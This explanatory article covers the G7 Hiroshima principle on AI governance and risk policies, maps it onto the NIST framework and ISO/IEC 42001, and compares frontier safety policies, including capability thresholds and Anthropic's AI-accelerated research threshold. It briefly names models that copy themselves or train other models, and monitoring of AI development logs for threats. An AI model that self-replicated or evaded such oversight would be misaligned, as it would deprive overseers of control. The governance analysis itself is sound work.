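# Hiroshima Guiding Principle five: AI governance and risk management policies for developers

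## What principle five asks of AI developers

The Hiroshima Guiding Principles are eleven voluntary principles for organizations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies in which the European Union also takes part, issued them in October 2023. Under principle five, a developer should write policies for governing its AI and managing the risks, carry them out, and publish them. The G7 named no standard that these policies have to meet, so much of their content depends on a few qualifying words in the principle and on how each developer reads them.

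The principles came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of G7 talks on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). G7 leaders started it at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, when they told ministers to set up a working group, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. On 30 October the leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles together with a Code of Conduct, a longer text whose eleven actions match the principles one for one. They also called on developers to commit to the Code and promised to review both texts as the technology changed (G7, 2023). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) later took on the reporting side, and on 7 February 2025 it launched a public questionnaire on how developers apply the Code (OECD, *How the G7’s new AI reporting framework could shape the future*).

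### Who should follow it, and with what force

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* are for organizations that develop or use "the most advanced AI systems". These include the most capable foundation models (large models that other people adapt to many tasks) and generative AI. The principles cover universities, charities and public bodies as well as companies. The G7 set no threshold of size, cost or computing power for "advanced", so developers of borderline systems have to decide for themselves whether the principles apply.

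In December 2023, the G7 ministers' *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extended all eleven principles to anyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". A hospital that buys a chatbot would therefore have reason to write its own governance policy, though a much smaller one than the chatbot's maker needs.

Following principle five is voluntary. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance", and neither the code nor the guiding principles provide for penalties or inspectors. Each jurisdiction may apply the texts in its own way, so one country can turn principle five into law while another copies it into guidance or leaves it alone. The G7 leaders meant developers to follow the actions while governments worked out more lasting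 and detailed rules.

Some people close to the process doubt that this is enough. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group in the process's community of partners, told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity that human rights need, and asked for enforceable law. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* reprints the statement. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because principle five alone gives an injured user no legal basis to sue.

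Governments have nevertheless kept building on the texts. G7 digital ministers met on 20 October 2026 to discuss the security of frontier AI and took the Hiroshima process as a base for closer cooperation, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Three weeks later, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). The signatories credited the Hiroshima process with some of the groundwork and committed themselves to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, which could eventually provide the standard of measurement that principle five lacks.

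### The wording and its terms

The G7 asks organizations, particularly developers of advanced AI, to "develop, implement and disclose AI governance and risk management policies". These policies should follow a risk-based approach and include privacy policies and mitigation measures. Developers should publish privacy policies "where appropriate", covering personal data, user prompts and system outputs. The G7 also expects them to set up and publish their governance policies and the organizational mechanisms for carrying them out. These mechanisms should include ways of holding people accountable and of evaluating and reducing risks, "where feasible" over the whole lifecycle, from design to use.

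The G7 did not define the main terms, so an example may help. Suppose a company called Heron trains a large language model and sells access to it.

A governance policy sets out in writing who makes decisions, who is accountable for them and who checks them. Heron's policy requires the chief risk officer to sign off on each model before it goes on sale, and an internal auditor to review those decisions twice a year. A risk management policy is a written procedure for finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring risks. At Heron, the safety team lists the ways a new model could cause harm, rates each one, assigns someone to deal with it and reassesses it every quarter.

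A privacy policy sets out what the company does with people's data. For example, Heron might keep prompts for thirty days and train on them only if the user agrees. A mitigation measure is a step that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter that blocks requests for help in making a nerve agent. In practice, these policies and measures overlap. The filter belongs in the risk management policy as the response to a specific risk, and the governance policy should name the person who may switch it off.

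A risk-based approach means matching the strength of safeguards to the likelihood and severity of the harm. Suppose Heron also sells a tool that summarizes staff meetings. When it fails, it usually garbles an action item, and someone who was at the meeting will probably notice. A page of analysis, one reviewer and a yearly check would be enough. Heron's new agent, however, can find flaws in software and exploit them without supervision, so a single misuse could shut down a hospital's computers. Before release, Heron would want to have outside specialists attack the model to find failures (red-teaming), limit who may use it and get approval from senior management. After release, it would have to keep monitoring the agent. The setting matters as much as the technology. If the meeting summarizer were used for medical consultations, a summary that left out an allergy could kill someone.

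A weakness here is that developers rate their own systems. If Heron rates its hacking agent as low risk, light safeguards follow and the paperwork will look consistent. Anyone judging a policy should therefore check how the developer arrived at the rating before checking whether the safeguards fit it.

### From the two texts to a checklist

Action 5, the matching item in the Code of Conduct, repeats nearly all of principle five and adds that developers should apply a risk management framework across the lifecycle, update their policies regularly, and have procedures and training so that staff know their duties and how the organization manages risk. The G7 did not pick a framework. Two candidates are the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

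Action 5 contains no list of risks either. Action 1 does, and a developer writing a risk management policy would do well to start there. It covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other law
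- threats to democratic values and human rights
- chain reactions that could harm an entire city or community

Principle five and Action 5 together contain thirteen items. In the list below, "expected" marks the items where the G7 used that word, the firmest in either text on this subject. A "softener" is a phrase that gives the developer a way to avoid doing what an item asks.

Develop

1. Write a governance policy that settles who decides, who is accountable and who checks. Expected.
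2. Write a risk management policy that follows a risk-based approach. No softener.
3. Apply a risk management framework across the lifecycle. Action 5 only. Softener: "as appropriate and relevant".
4. Write a privacy policy for personal data, prompts and outputs. No softener on the writing.
5. Choose mitigation measures for the risks that turn up. No softener.

Implement

6. Set up the organizational mechanisms, such as a review committee or a responsible officer, that carry out the policies. Expected.
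7. Run accountability and governance processes that find, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. Softener: "where feasible".
8. Train staff in their duties and in the organization's risk practices. Action 5 only. No softener.
9. Update the policies regularly. Action 5 only. No softener, but no interval either.

Disclose

10. Publish the governance policy. Expected.
11. Publish an account of the organizational mechanisms. Expected.
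12. Publish the risk management policy, including the mitigation measures. No softener, though the word "expected" does not reach it.
13. Publish the privacy policy. Softener: "where appropriate".

Item 12 is better read as asking developers to make both their governance policies and their risk management policies public. The opening line applies the same three verbs to both, and Action 5 also has developers disclose both. However, the sentence with "expected" in it covers only governance policies and mechanisms, so Heron could publish a chart of who approves what, keep its risk procedure private, and maintain that it had done what the G7 expects. How much detail the published policies should contain is an open question.

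The phrase "where appropriate" lets a developer leave a privacy policy unpublished. That makes sense for a research model used only inside Heron, since the public doesn't enter anything into it, but much less sense for a chatbot with a million users. The phrase applies only to publication, so Heron should still have the policy and follow it. National privacy law may require publication even where the principle does not.

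"Where feasible" lets a developer skip stages of the lifecycle. If Heron releases its model for anyone to download, it cannot monitor what people do with their copies, so it can fairly leave that monitoring out. That reason does not excuse skipping an assessment before release. The drafting history supports this narrow reading. The G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, from earlier in October 2023, applied the processes throughout the lifecycle without qualification. The G7 then added "where feasible" directly before "throughout the AI lifecycle" and changed nothing else of substance in principle five. The phrase therefore seems to qualify only how much of the lifecycle the processes should cover, and it does not excuse a developer for having no processes at all.

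The phrase "as appropriate and relevant" in Action 5 lets a developer leave out the parts of a framework that don't fit its work. For instance, a company that adapts someone else's model has no original training run to assess. A broad reading of the phrase could excuse having no framework at all, which would make the sentence meaningless.

The G7 also wants every principle applied in a manner "commensurate to the risks", so a small developer of a harmless system can meet any item with a brief response. Each developer decides what is appropriate or feasible, because nobody is assigned to rule on it. A careful developer will record its reason for each omission, and an outside reader can fairly count any unexplained omission as a gap.

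### Japan's guidelines as a case of national uptake

Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, has since included the texts in its domestic guidance. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, includes principle five and reproduces Action 5 in full. The Guidelines are non-binding, and the two ministries still rely on voluntary effort by businesses, even though Japan's act on AI research and use took full effect in September 2025.

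The ministries give the G7 principles more weight than the G7 Code of Conduct. They say businesses involved with any AI system "should act in accordance with" the principles for all AI actors, which include principle five, but they only encourage developers of advanced systems to refer to the Code. The two ministries' marked-up edition shows that version 1.1 was stronger, saying developers "should comply with" the Code. A Japanese developer therefore has firmer guidance to follow principle five than to follow Action 5 of the Code, which covers the framework, regular updates and staff training. Both English editions are provisional translations, so small differences in wording may not matter, but the difference between complying with a text and referring to it is hard to attribute to translation.

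In other places the ministries are more concrete than the G7. They define AI governance as the technical, organizational and social arrangements that keep AI's risks at a level stakeholders can accept while getting the most benefit from it. Under their risk-based approach, a business estimates the impact and probability of harm in the field where it uses the AI, then fits its measures to that estimate. They warn that too many measures can hold back useful AI. They also say each business should appoint a person responsible for accountability, keep records, and repeatedly analyze risks, set goals, design and operate a management system, and evaluate the results.

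The ministries also qualify disclosure in their Guidelines, under which businesses should establish and publicly report policies on AI governance or privacy "as necessary". Their *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026) omits those words from the same item, so a compliance officer who reads only these summary slides will think the duty to publish is firmer than it is in the Guidelines.

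## Writing and running the policy with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The G7 names no standard in principle five, but under principle ten, developers should adopt international technical standards where appropriate. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* includes a question about whether a developer uses "international technical standards or best practices" for its risk management and governance policies. A developer could cite ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a best practice. It could also answer no and still meet principle five with its own policies, though it would then have to persuade readers that those policies had no obvious gaps.

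### What the four NIST functions produce on paper

NIST released the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each numbered outcome describes a condition the organization should meet. Under Govern 2.1, for example, staff know who is responsible for what. NIST says the list is not a checklist and lets each organization choose the outcomes that suit it. An outsider therefore learns little from a developer's statement that it follows the framework unless the developer also says which outcomes it left out.

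Govern covers the whole organization, and its main product is the governance policy. Heron, the invented company from the previous section, would write down who does each part of the risk work (Govern 2.1), make executives responsible for decisions about risk (2.3), train staff and partners (2.2) and set how often it reviews the process (1.5). It would also keep an inventory of its AI systems and a procedure for retiring them.

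Heron can then apply the other three functions to one system at a time. It maps a chatbot by describing its purpose, its users, the laws that apply, its limitations and the parts that came from other companies. Heron also records the likelihood and size of each possible harm, and its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear to reach its goals. By this point Heron should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the chatbot.

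Measuring produces a test report. Heron starts with the most serious risks, records its test sets and metrics, and writes down any risk that it cannot or will not measure. People who did not build the system should take part. Measure 2.10 covers privacy, and under Measure 2.6 the remaining risk should not exceed the tolerance.

To manage the risks, Heron records whether the release should go ahead, whether it will reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk, and what risk remains for customers and users. It also names the people who can switch the system off, and plans how to monitor it and respond to incidents.

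NIST does not say how much risk is too much. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) advises organizations to follow existing rules for their sector and, where none exist, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It also says that if severe harm is already happening or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage the risk. But the organization still decides whether it has reached that point, just as developers rate their own systems under principle five.

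### The generative AI profile and the unfinished revision

For generative AI there is a companion profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It covers twelve risks, including help with weapons, false answers that sound confident, harmful bias and loss of privacy. NIST attaches suggested actions to many of the framework's outcomes, and several of those under govern call for a specific document:

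- minimum thresholds that a system must meet before release
- a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk
- a test plan for weapons and hacking risks, written before work starts on a highly capable model
- a policy for keeping old test records

The privacy material is useful for anyone writing a privacy policy. A model can repeat personal data from its training set, and it can also infer sensitive information by combining scattered facts that no user gave it. A policy that covers only the data a company stores would miss these inferences.

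Parts of the profile are dated. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so its twelve risks do not include models that copy themselves or train other models, which the G7 lists in Action 1. NIST also cited research in which language models gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so a developer of a newer model needs to run its own tests. Frontier safety policies, which set capability thresholds for such dangers, address some of these gaps.

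NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes version 1.0 of the main framework as under revision. According to a notice in NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's renamed topic page on AI, still listed the framework under its old name after an update on 30 September 2026.

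The outcomes on workforce diversity (Govern 3) and environmental impact (Measure 2.12) seem most likely to be cut, along with much of the profile's material on false information. The instruction does not affect the four functions. A developer can keep using version 1.0 if its policy states the version number. It should also keep disinformation on its risk list whatever NIST does, because Action 1 covers threats to democratic values.

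NIST has been adding material to supplement the framework, none of which replaces version 1.0. It released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, as the National Law Review reported, and a concept note for operators of critical infrastructure in April 2026. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide on weighing technology risks, including AI, against a company's other risks, with comments open until 7 December.

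### ISO/IEC 42001 in working order

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to run its AI work. The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)* from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry, describes the standard as suitable for organizations of every size and sector. Unlike the NIST framework, it contains requirements, and to be certified a company must meet all of those in clauses 4 to 10.

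Heron would begin with the scope (clause 4.3), which defines the products and activities that the management system covers. It could include the chatbot and leave out the hacking agent, which would cost less but make the result less informative. Top management then adopts an AI policy (5.2) that commits Heron to meeting the applicable requirements and to continual improvement. It also assigns roles (5.3), and someone must be responsible for reporting to top management on how well the system is working.

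The risk assessment comes next (6.1.2). Heron needs criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and a method consistent enough that two assessors looking at the same chatbot would reach similar results. A separate impact assessment (6.1.4) covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. If a diagnosis leaked, Heron might pay only a modest fine while the patient lost a job, so a company that counted only its own losses would rate that risk too low. Heron has to take the impact assessment's findings into account in its risk assessment.

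Heron decides which controls each risk needs (6.1.3) and compares them with the 38 controls in Annex A of the standard. It records the result in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or leaving out each control. Management approves the plan and accepts the risks that remain. The Annex A controls are general. One covers data quality, for instance, but none specifies a filter for leaked addresses. For more concrete ideas, Heron could search the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, sorted by who acts, when, and against which risk.

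The training clauses (7.2 and 7.3) require people to be competent for their jobs, with evidence on file, and to know the AI policy. Internal audits (9.2) happen at planned intervals, and the auditors must be impartial, so nobody should check their own work. In the management review (9.3), top management looks at audit results and changes in circumstances and decides what to alter. Suppose Heron's auditor finds in May that three new engineers can switch off the leak filter but have had no training. At the June review, management removes their access until they have done the course, and changes the policy so that every newcomer takes it in their first week.

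### What a certificate shows

Independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify companies. They normally read a company's documents first, then check its practice through interviews and samples of records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

Amazon Web Services announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 for a handful of services, including Bedrock, its platform for renting AI models. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Certificates can lapse or change in scope, so readers should check the current one's scope and expiry date, and whether a national accreditation body recognizes the certifier.

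A valid certificate is good evidence that a company has a working management system within the stated scope, but weak evidence about any particular model. The auditors do not measure the chatbot's leak rate themselves, and the standard sets no maximum, so a company that tolerates a very high rate could pass by following its own procedure.

### Matching the checklist to both documents

The table covers the "develop" and "implement" items of the checklist in the previous section. References beginning with A are to Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001.

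| Checklist item | Place in NIST's framework | Place in ISO/IEC 42001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance policy | Govern 1.4, 2.1, 2.3 | 5.2, 5.3, A.2, A.3 | Little; the developer picks the people |
| 2. Risk management policy | Govern 1.3, 1.4; Map 1.5 | 6.1 | Neither sets an acceptable level of risk |
| 3. Framework across the lifecycle | All four functions | Clauses 4 to 10, A.6 | NIST users may leave parts out |
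| 4. Privacy policy | Govern 1.1; Measure 2.10 | A.2.3, A.7 (partial) | Neither calls for a policy on personal data, prompts and outputs |
| 5. Mitigation measures | Manage 1.2, 1.3 | 6.1.3, Annex A | Neither says how well a measure must work |
| 6. Organizational mechanisms | Govern 2; Manage 2.4 | 5.3, 9.3, A.3 | Neither requires a risk committee |
| 7. Accountability and risk processes | Govern 1.5; Measure 1.3; Manage 4.1 | 8, 9.2, A.5, A.6 | NIST has independent assessment but no formal internal audit |
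| 8. Staff training | Govern 2.2 | 7.2, 7.3 | Little; neither fixes the content |
| 9. Regular updates | Govern 1.5 | 9.3, 10.1, A.2.4 | Neither sets an interval |

Item 4 has the widest gap. A developer could follow both documents carefully and still have no policy telling users what happens to their prompts. It has to write that policy separately, starting from national privacy law. ISO/IEC 27701, a standard for managing privacy, can help.

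### Choosing one, the other or both

The NIST framework is a good starting point for a developer that mainly needs help deciding what to test. The documents are free, and a team can begin with a single model. However, NIST issues no certificate, so customers have to rely on the developer's own account of the result. A developer that sells to banks or hospitals, where purchasing departments often want an independent check, has more reason to pay for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

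Large developers probably want both. ISO/IEC 42001 supplies the yearly routine of audit and review, and the NIST profile supplies many of the risks and tests that go into it. Adopting the second should take less work than adopting the first, since many rows of the table overlap. NIST also publishes crosswalks that match its framework to other documents.

Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 will do much for a company whose managers don't care about the results. NIST concedes that using its framework will not by itself create accountability or the right incentives, and that both depend on commitment from senior management.

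Small firms can manage with less. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, updated in February 2026, is a multiple-choice self-assessment on ten topics. Its questions cover, for example, whether a firm keeps a record of its AI systems, whether its AI policy assigns clear roles, how often it reviews that policy, and whether it has set conditions for when it would stop using a system. ISED points organizations with fewer than 500 employees to a Canadian standard, CAN/DGSI 101:2025, and suggests buying from suppliers that a government has already vetted. ISED wrote mainly for firms that use AI, so its advice is less useful to firms that train their own models.

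A firm of twelve people that adapts another company's model to draft letters for landlords could manage with five short documents: a two-page policy that names a responsible person and a deputy, a list of AI systems, a table of risks with a name and a date beside each, a log of release decisions, and a privacy policy. The whole staff can do the training in an afternoon. The founder shouldn't audit her own decisions, but her accountant or a counterpart at another firm could read the log once a year.

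### An invented example: a chatbot that leaks personal data

This case is fictional, and so are its numbers. Heron's chatbot gives 100 million answers a month. Tests suggest that 1 answer in 100,000 contains someone's personal data, such as a home address from the training set, which makes 1,000 leaks a month. Heron's risk management policy tolerates 100. The company plans to add a filter, and the sum is simple:

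leaks that remain = answers × leak rate × share of leaks that the filter misses

The release goes ahead if the filter stops more than 90% of leaks. Out of 1,000 leaks, a filter that stops 95% leaves 50, which is few enough to release, but one that stops 80% leaves 200, which is too many.

The safety team runs the tests, but the chief risk officer makes the decision, because the governance policy assigns it to her and her bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. If she refuses, the team can improve the filter, remove personal data from the training set or open the chatbot to fewer people. At 50 million answers a month, even the weaker filter would leave only 100 leaks.

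If she approves, the log lists the versions of the model and the filter, the leak rate, the number of answers tested, the tolerance and who set it, the 50 leaks expected to remain, her name and the date. This entry records the release decision and the remaining risk, as NIST asks (Manage 1.1 and 1.4), and management's acceptance of that risk under ISO/IEC 42001. Heron tests again on live answers after thirty days, then every quarter, and before any change to the model or the filter. It also tests when traffic grows, because at 200 million answers a month the better filter would leave 100 leaks, the most the tolerance allows. If a retest shows more than 100 leaks a month, the officer restricts the chatbot or switches it off, under a plan Heron wrote before launch.

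All of this depends on the leak rate of 1 in 100,000. If the team found one leak in 100,000 test answers, the 95% confidence interval would include rates as high as 5.6 in 100,000, which means about 5,600 leaks a month and 280 after filtering. If the team had found 20 leaks in 2 million answers, the estimate would be the same, but the upper limit would fall to about 1.54 in 100,000, leaving 77 leaks a month after filtering. The filter's success rate is also uncertain. If it caught 19 of 20 planted leaks, its true success rate could be as low as 75%, and 250 leaks a month would get through at the original leak rate.

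A large sample can also mislead if it doesn't reflect how people use the system. NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. Testers who ask for recipes and travel tips will not find the leaks that a stalker finds by asking for one person's address in many ways. If the team counts leaked phone numbers but not medical details, the measured leak rate will be too low. People from outside the development team are more likely to catch these mistakes, which is a good reason to involve them before the officer signs.

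The tolerance can fail too, and it leaves less trace. Suppose Heron has only the 80% filter a week before launch, and a product manager gets the tolerance raised from 100 leaks a month to 250. The remaining leaks still expose the data of 200 people a month, but they are now within the tolerance. Heron's documents agree with one another, and it has broken no numerical limit in the NIST framework or the ISO standard, because neither sets one.

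To prevent this, someone outside the product team should set Heron's tolerance before anyone sees the test results. The written reason for it should be about harm to people. A hundred leaked diagnoses can do more harm than a hundred leaked email addresses, so a single total may be too crude. Privacy law may also require Heron to report a leak that falls within the tolerance. Heron needs to log every later change with a name, a date and a new reason. If the log shows that the tolerance rose a week before launch, the auditor should treat the approval as unsupported until Heron gives a reason other than the launch.

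## Frontier safety policies: setting thresholds and acting on them

Heron's product manager could raise the leak tolerance a week before launch without anyone outside the company knowing. Similarly relaxing a limit on a model that can help someone make a nerve agent could kill many people, and neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a limit for that risk. Several developers of the most capable models have therefore also published frontier safety policies, which state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do when a model has them. A company can still change those thresholds, but outsiders can see that it has.

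### From a named harm to a release decision

Suppose Heron writes such a policy for its hacking agent. Heron first names the harm it wants to prevent, which is a criminal with little training using the agent to shut down hospitals. Nobody can measure that harm before release, so Heron sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the harm becomes realistic. The threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

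Heron's specialists then try the agent on copies of real networks. They give it good tools and many attempts, and switch off its refusals because a determined attacker may get past them. If the agent fails, that is weak evidence of safety, since better testers might have gotten it to succeed. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy, it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing before it answers. It also had not designed one set of tests to give the safety margin the policy called for.

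If the agent reaches the threshold, Heron applies stronger safeguards. Some, such as filters and checks on customers' identities, prevent misuse. Others prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run a copy without filters. A named person decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release, and Heron reviews the decision when the model or the threat changes.

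Developers sometimes cannot tell from tests whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under its policy, a critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as before release.

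### Biological and chemical weapons in three policies

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on a risk that all three cover. Anthropic and OpenAI each set two thresholds for this risk, and the table gives the lower one from each.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
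|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Threshold | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
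| Required safeguard | Filters on inputs and outputs, access controls, red-teaming, protection of weights | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and security controls | A written argument that the risk is acceptable before general release, and security controls |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule it | An internal governance body |
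| How the policy may change | Chief executive and officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI revises it, with a review at least once a year | Google DeepMind revises it as its understanding of the risks develops |

The thresholds look similar, but whether a model reaches one also depends on what the company compares it with. OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, on novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a year is sensible because if each company compared its new model with its rivals' current ones, every release would add only a little danger, and no model might ever reach a threshold.

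OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly discloses the change and it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic can argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must also approve the risk report.

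A safeguard that a developer has published may not be running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 11 months for exchanges with contractors, 133 million in total. Anthropic itself disclosed this to the public, and its policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. The disclosure counts in favor of the reporting rule, though 11 months is a long time for a safeguard against mass killing to be partly off.

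### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because if models improve much faster, other dangers could arrive before anyone has built the safeguards. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

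Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

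In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was also just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it called a figure above two plausible. The public statement agreed with the private estimate but was more certain. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it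 plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

This was METR's second complaint about such a report. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey.

METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day as its review. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main estimate from a composite of many benchmarks was 1.9 times, though other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up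 by October.

Outsiders would have struggled to reach this result themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other developers speed up, so readers can't check much of METR's judgment.

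In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the safety report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reads these two statements as compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. That seems right, because the policy counts expected as well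 as observed acceleration.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Under the policy, its plan at this point is to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats
- test its models systematically for dangerous behavior
- get better at breaking its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
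- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party

Anthropic must delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

Some of the work had begun before the announcement. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, and METR had reviewed the relevant part of the August report. The next risk report, due by February 2027, is the place to look for evidence of the logging and testing. The policy is unclear about outside review of that report. The plan above includes one, but a stricter clause that sets rules on the reviewer's access and independence applies only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its announcement on models it expects to build, so that clause may not apply.

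### Can a company rewrite its own limits?

The obvious criticism of these policies is that companies write the thresholds that bind them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, but would still prefer them to honor thresholds as written.

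Critics can point to several changes in developers' policies. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard had to stop, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It revised its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July change made the threshold harder to meet, because steady or slowing overall progress no longer counts, even if AI has made that progress much faster than it would otherwise be.

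The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the May 2025 version, the company could deploy a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

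The companies also reply that the science changes. Anthropic has explained that fixed tests go out of date and that a long list of required controls proved too rigid. This is a good reason to replace a test that no longer measures the danger, but a weaker one for loosening a safeguard just before it applies. The July revision is a less damaging example of such loosening than it first appears, because Anthropic announced four months later that it had met even the narrower threshold.

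In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, cautiously supports the rewrite. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anyone judging a policy can at least compare the date of each change with the release dates of the company's models. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing a log of changes and, for most versions, a marked-up copy.

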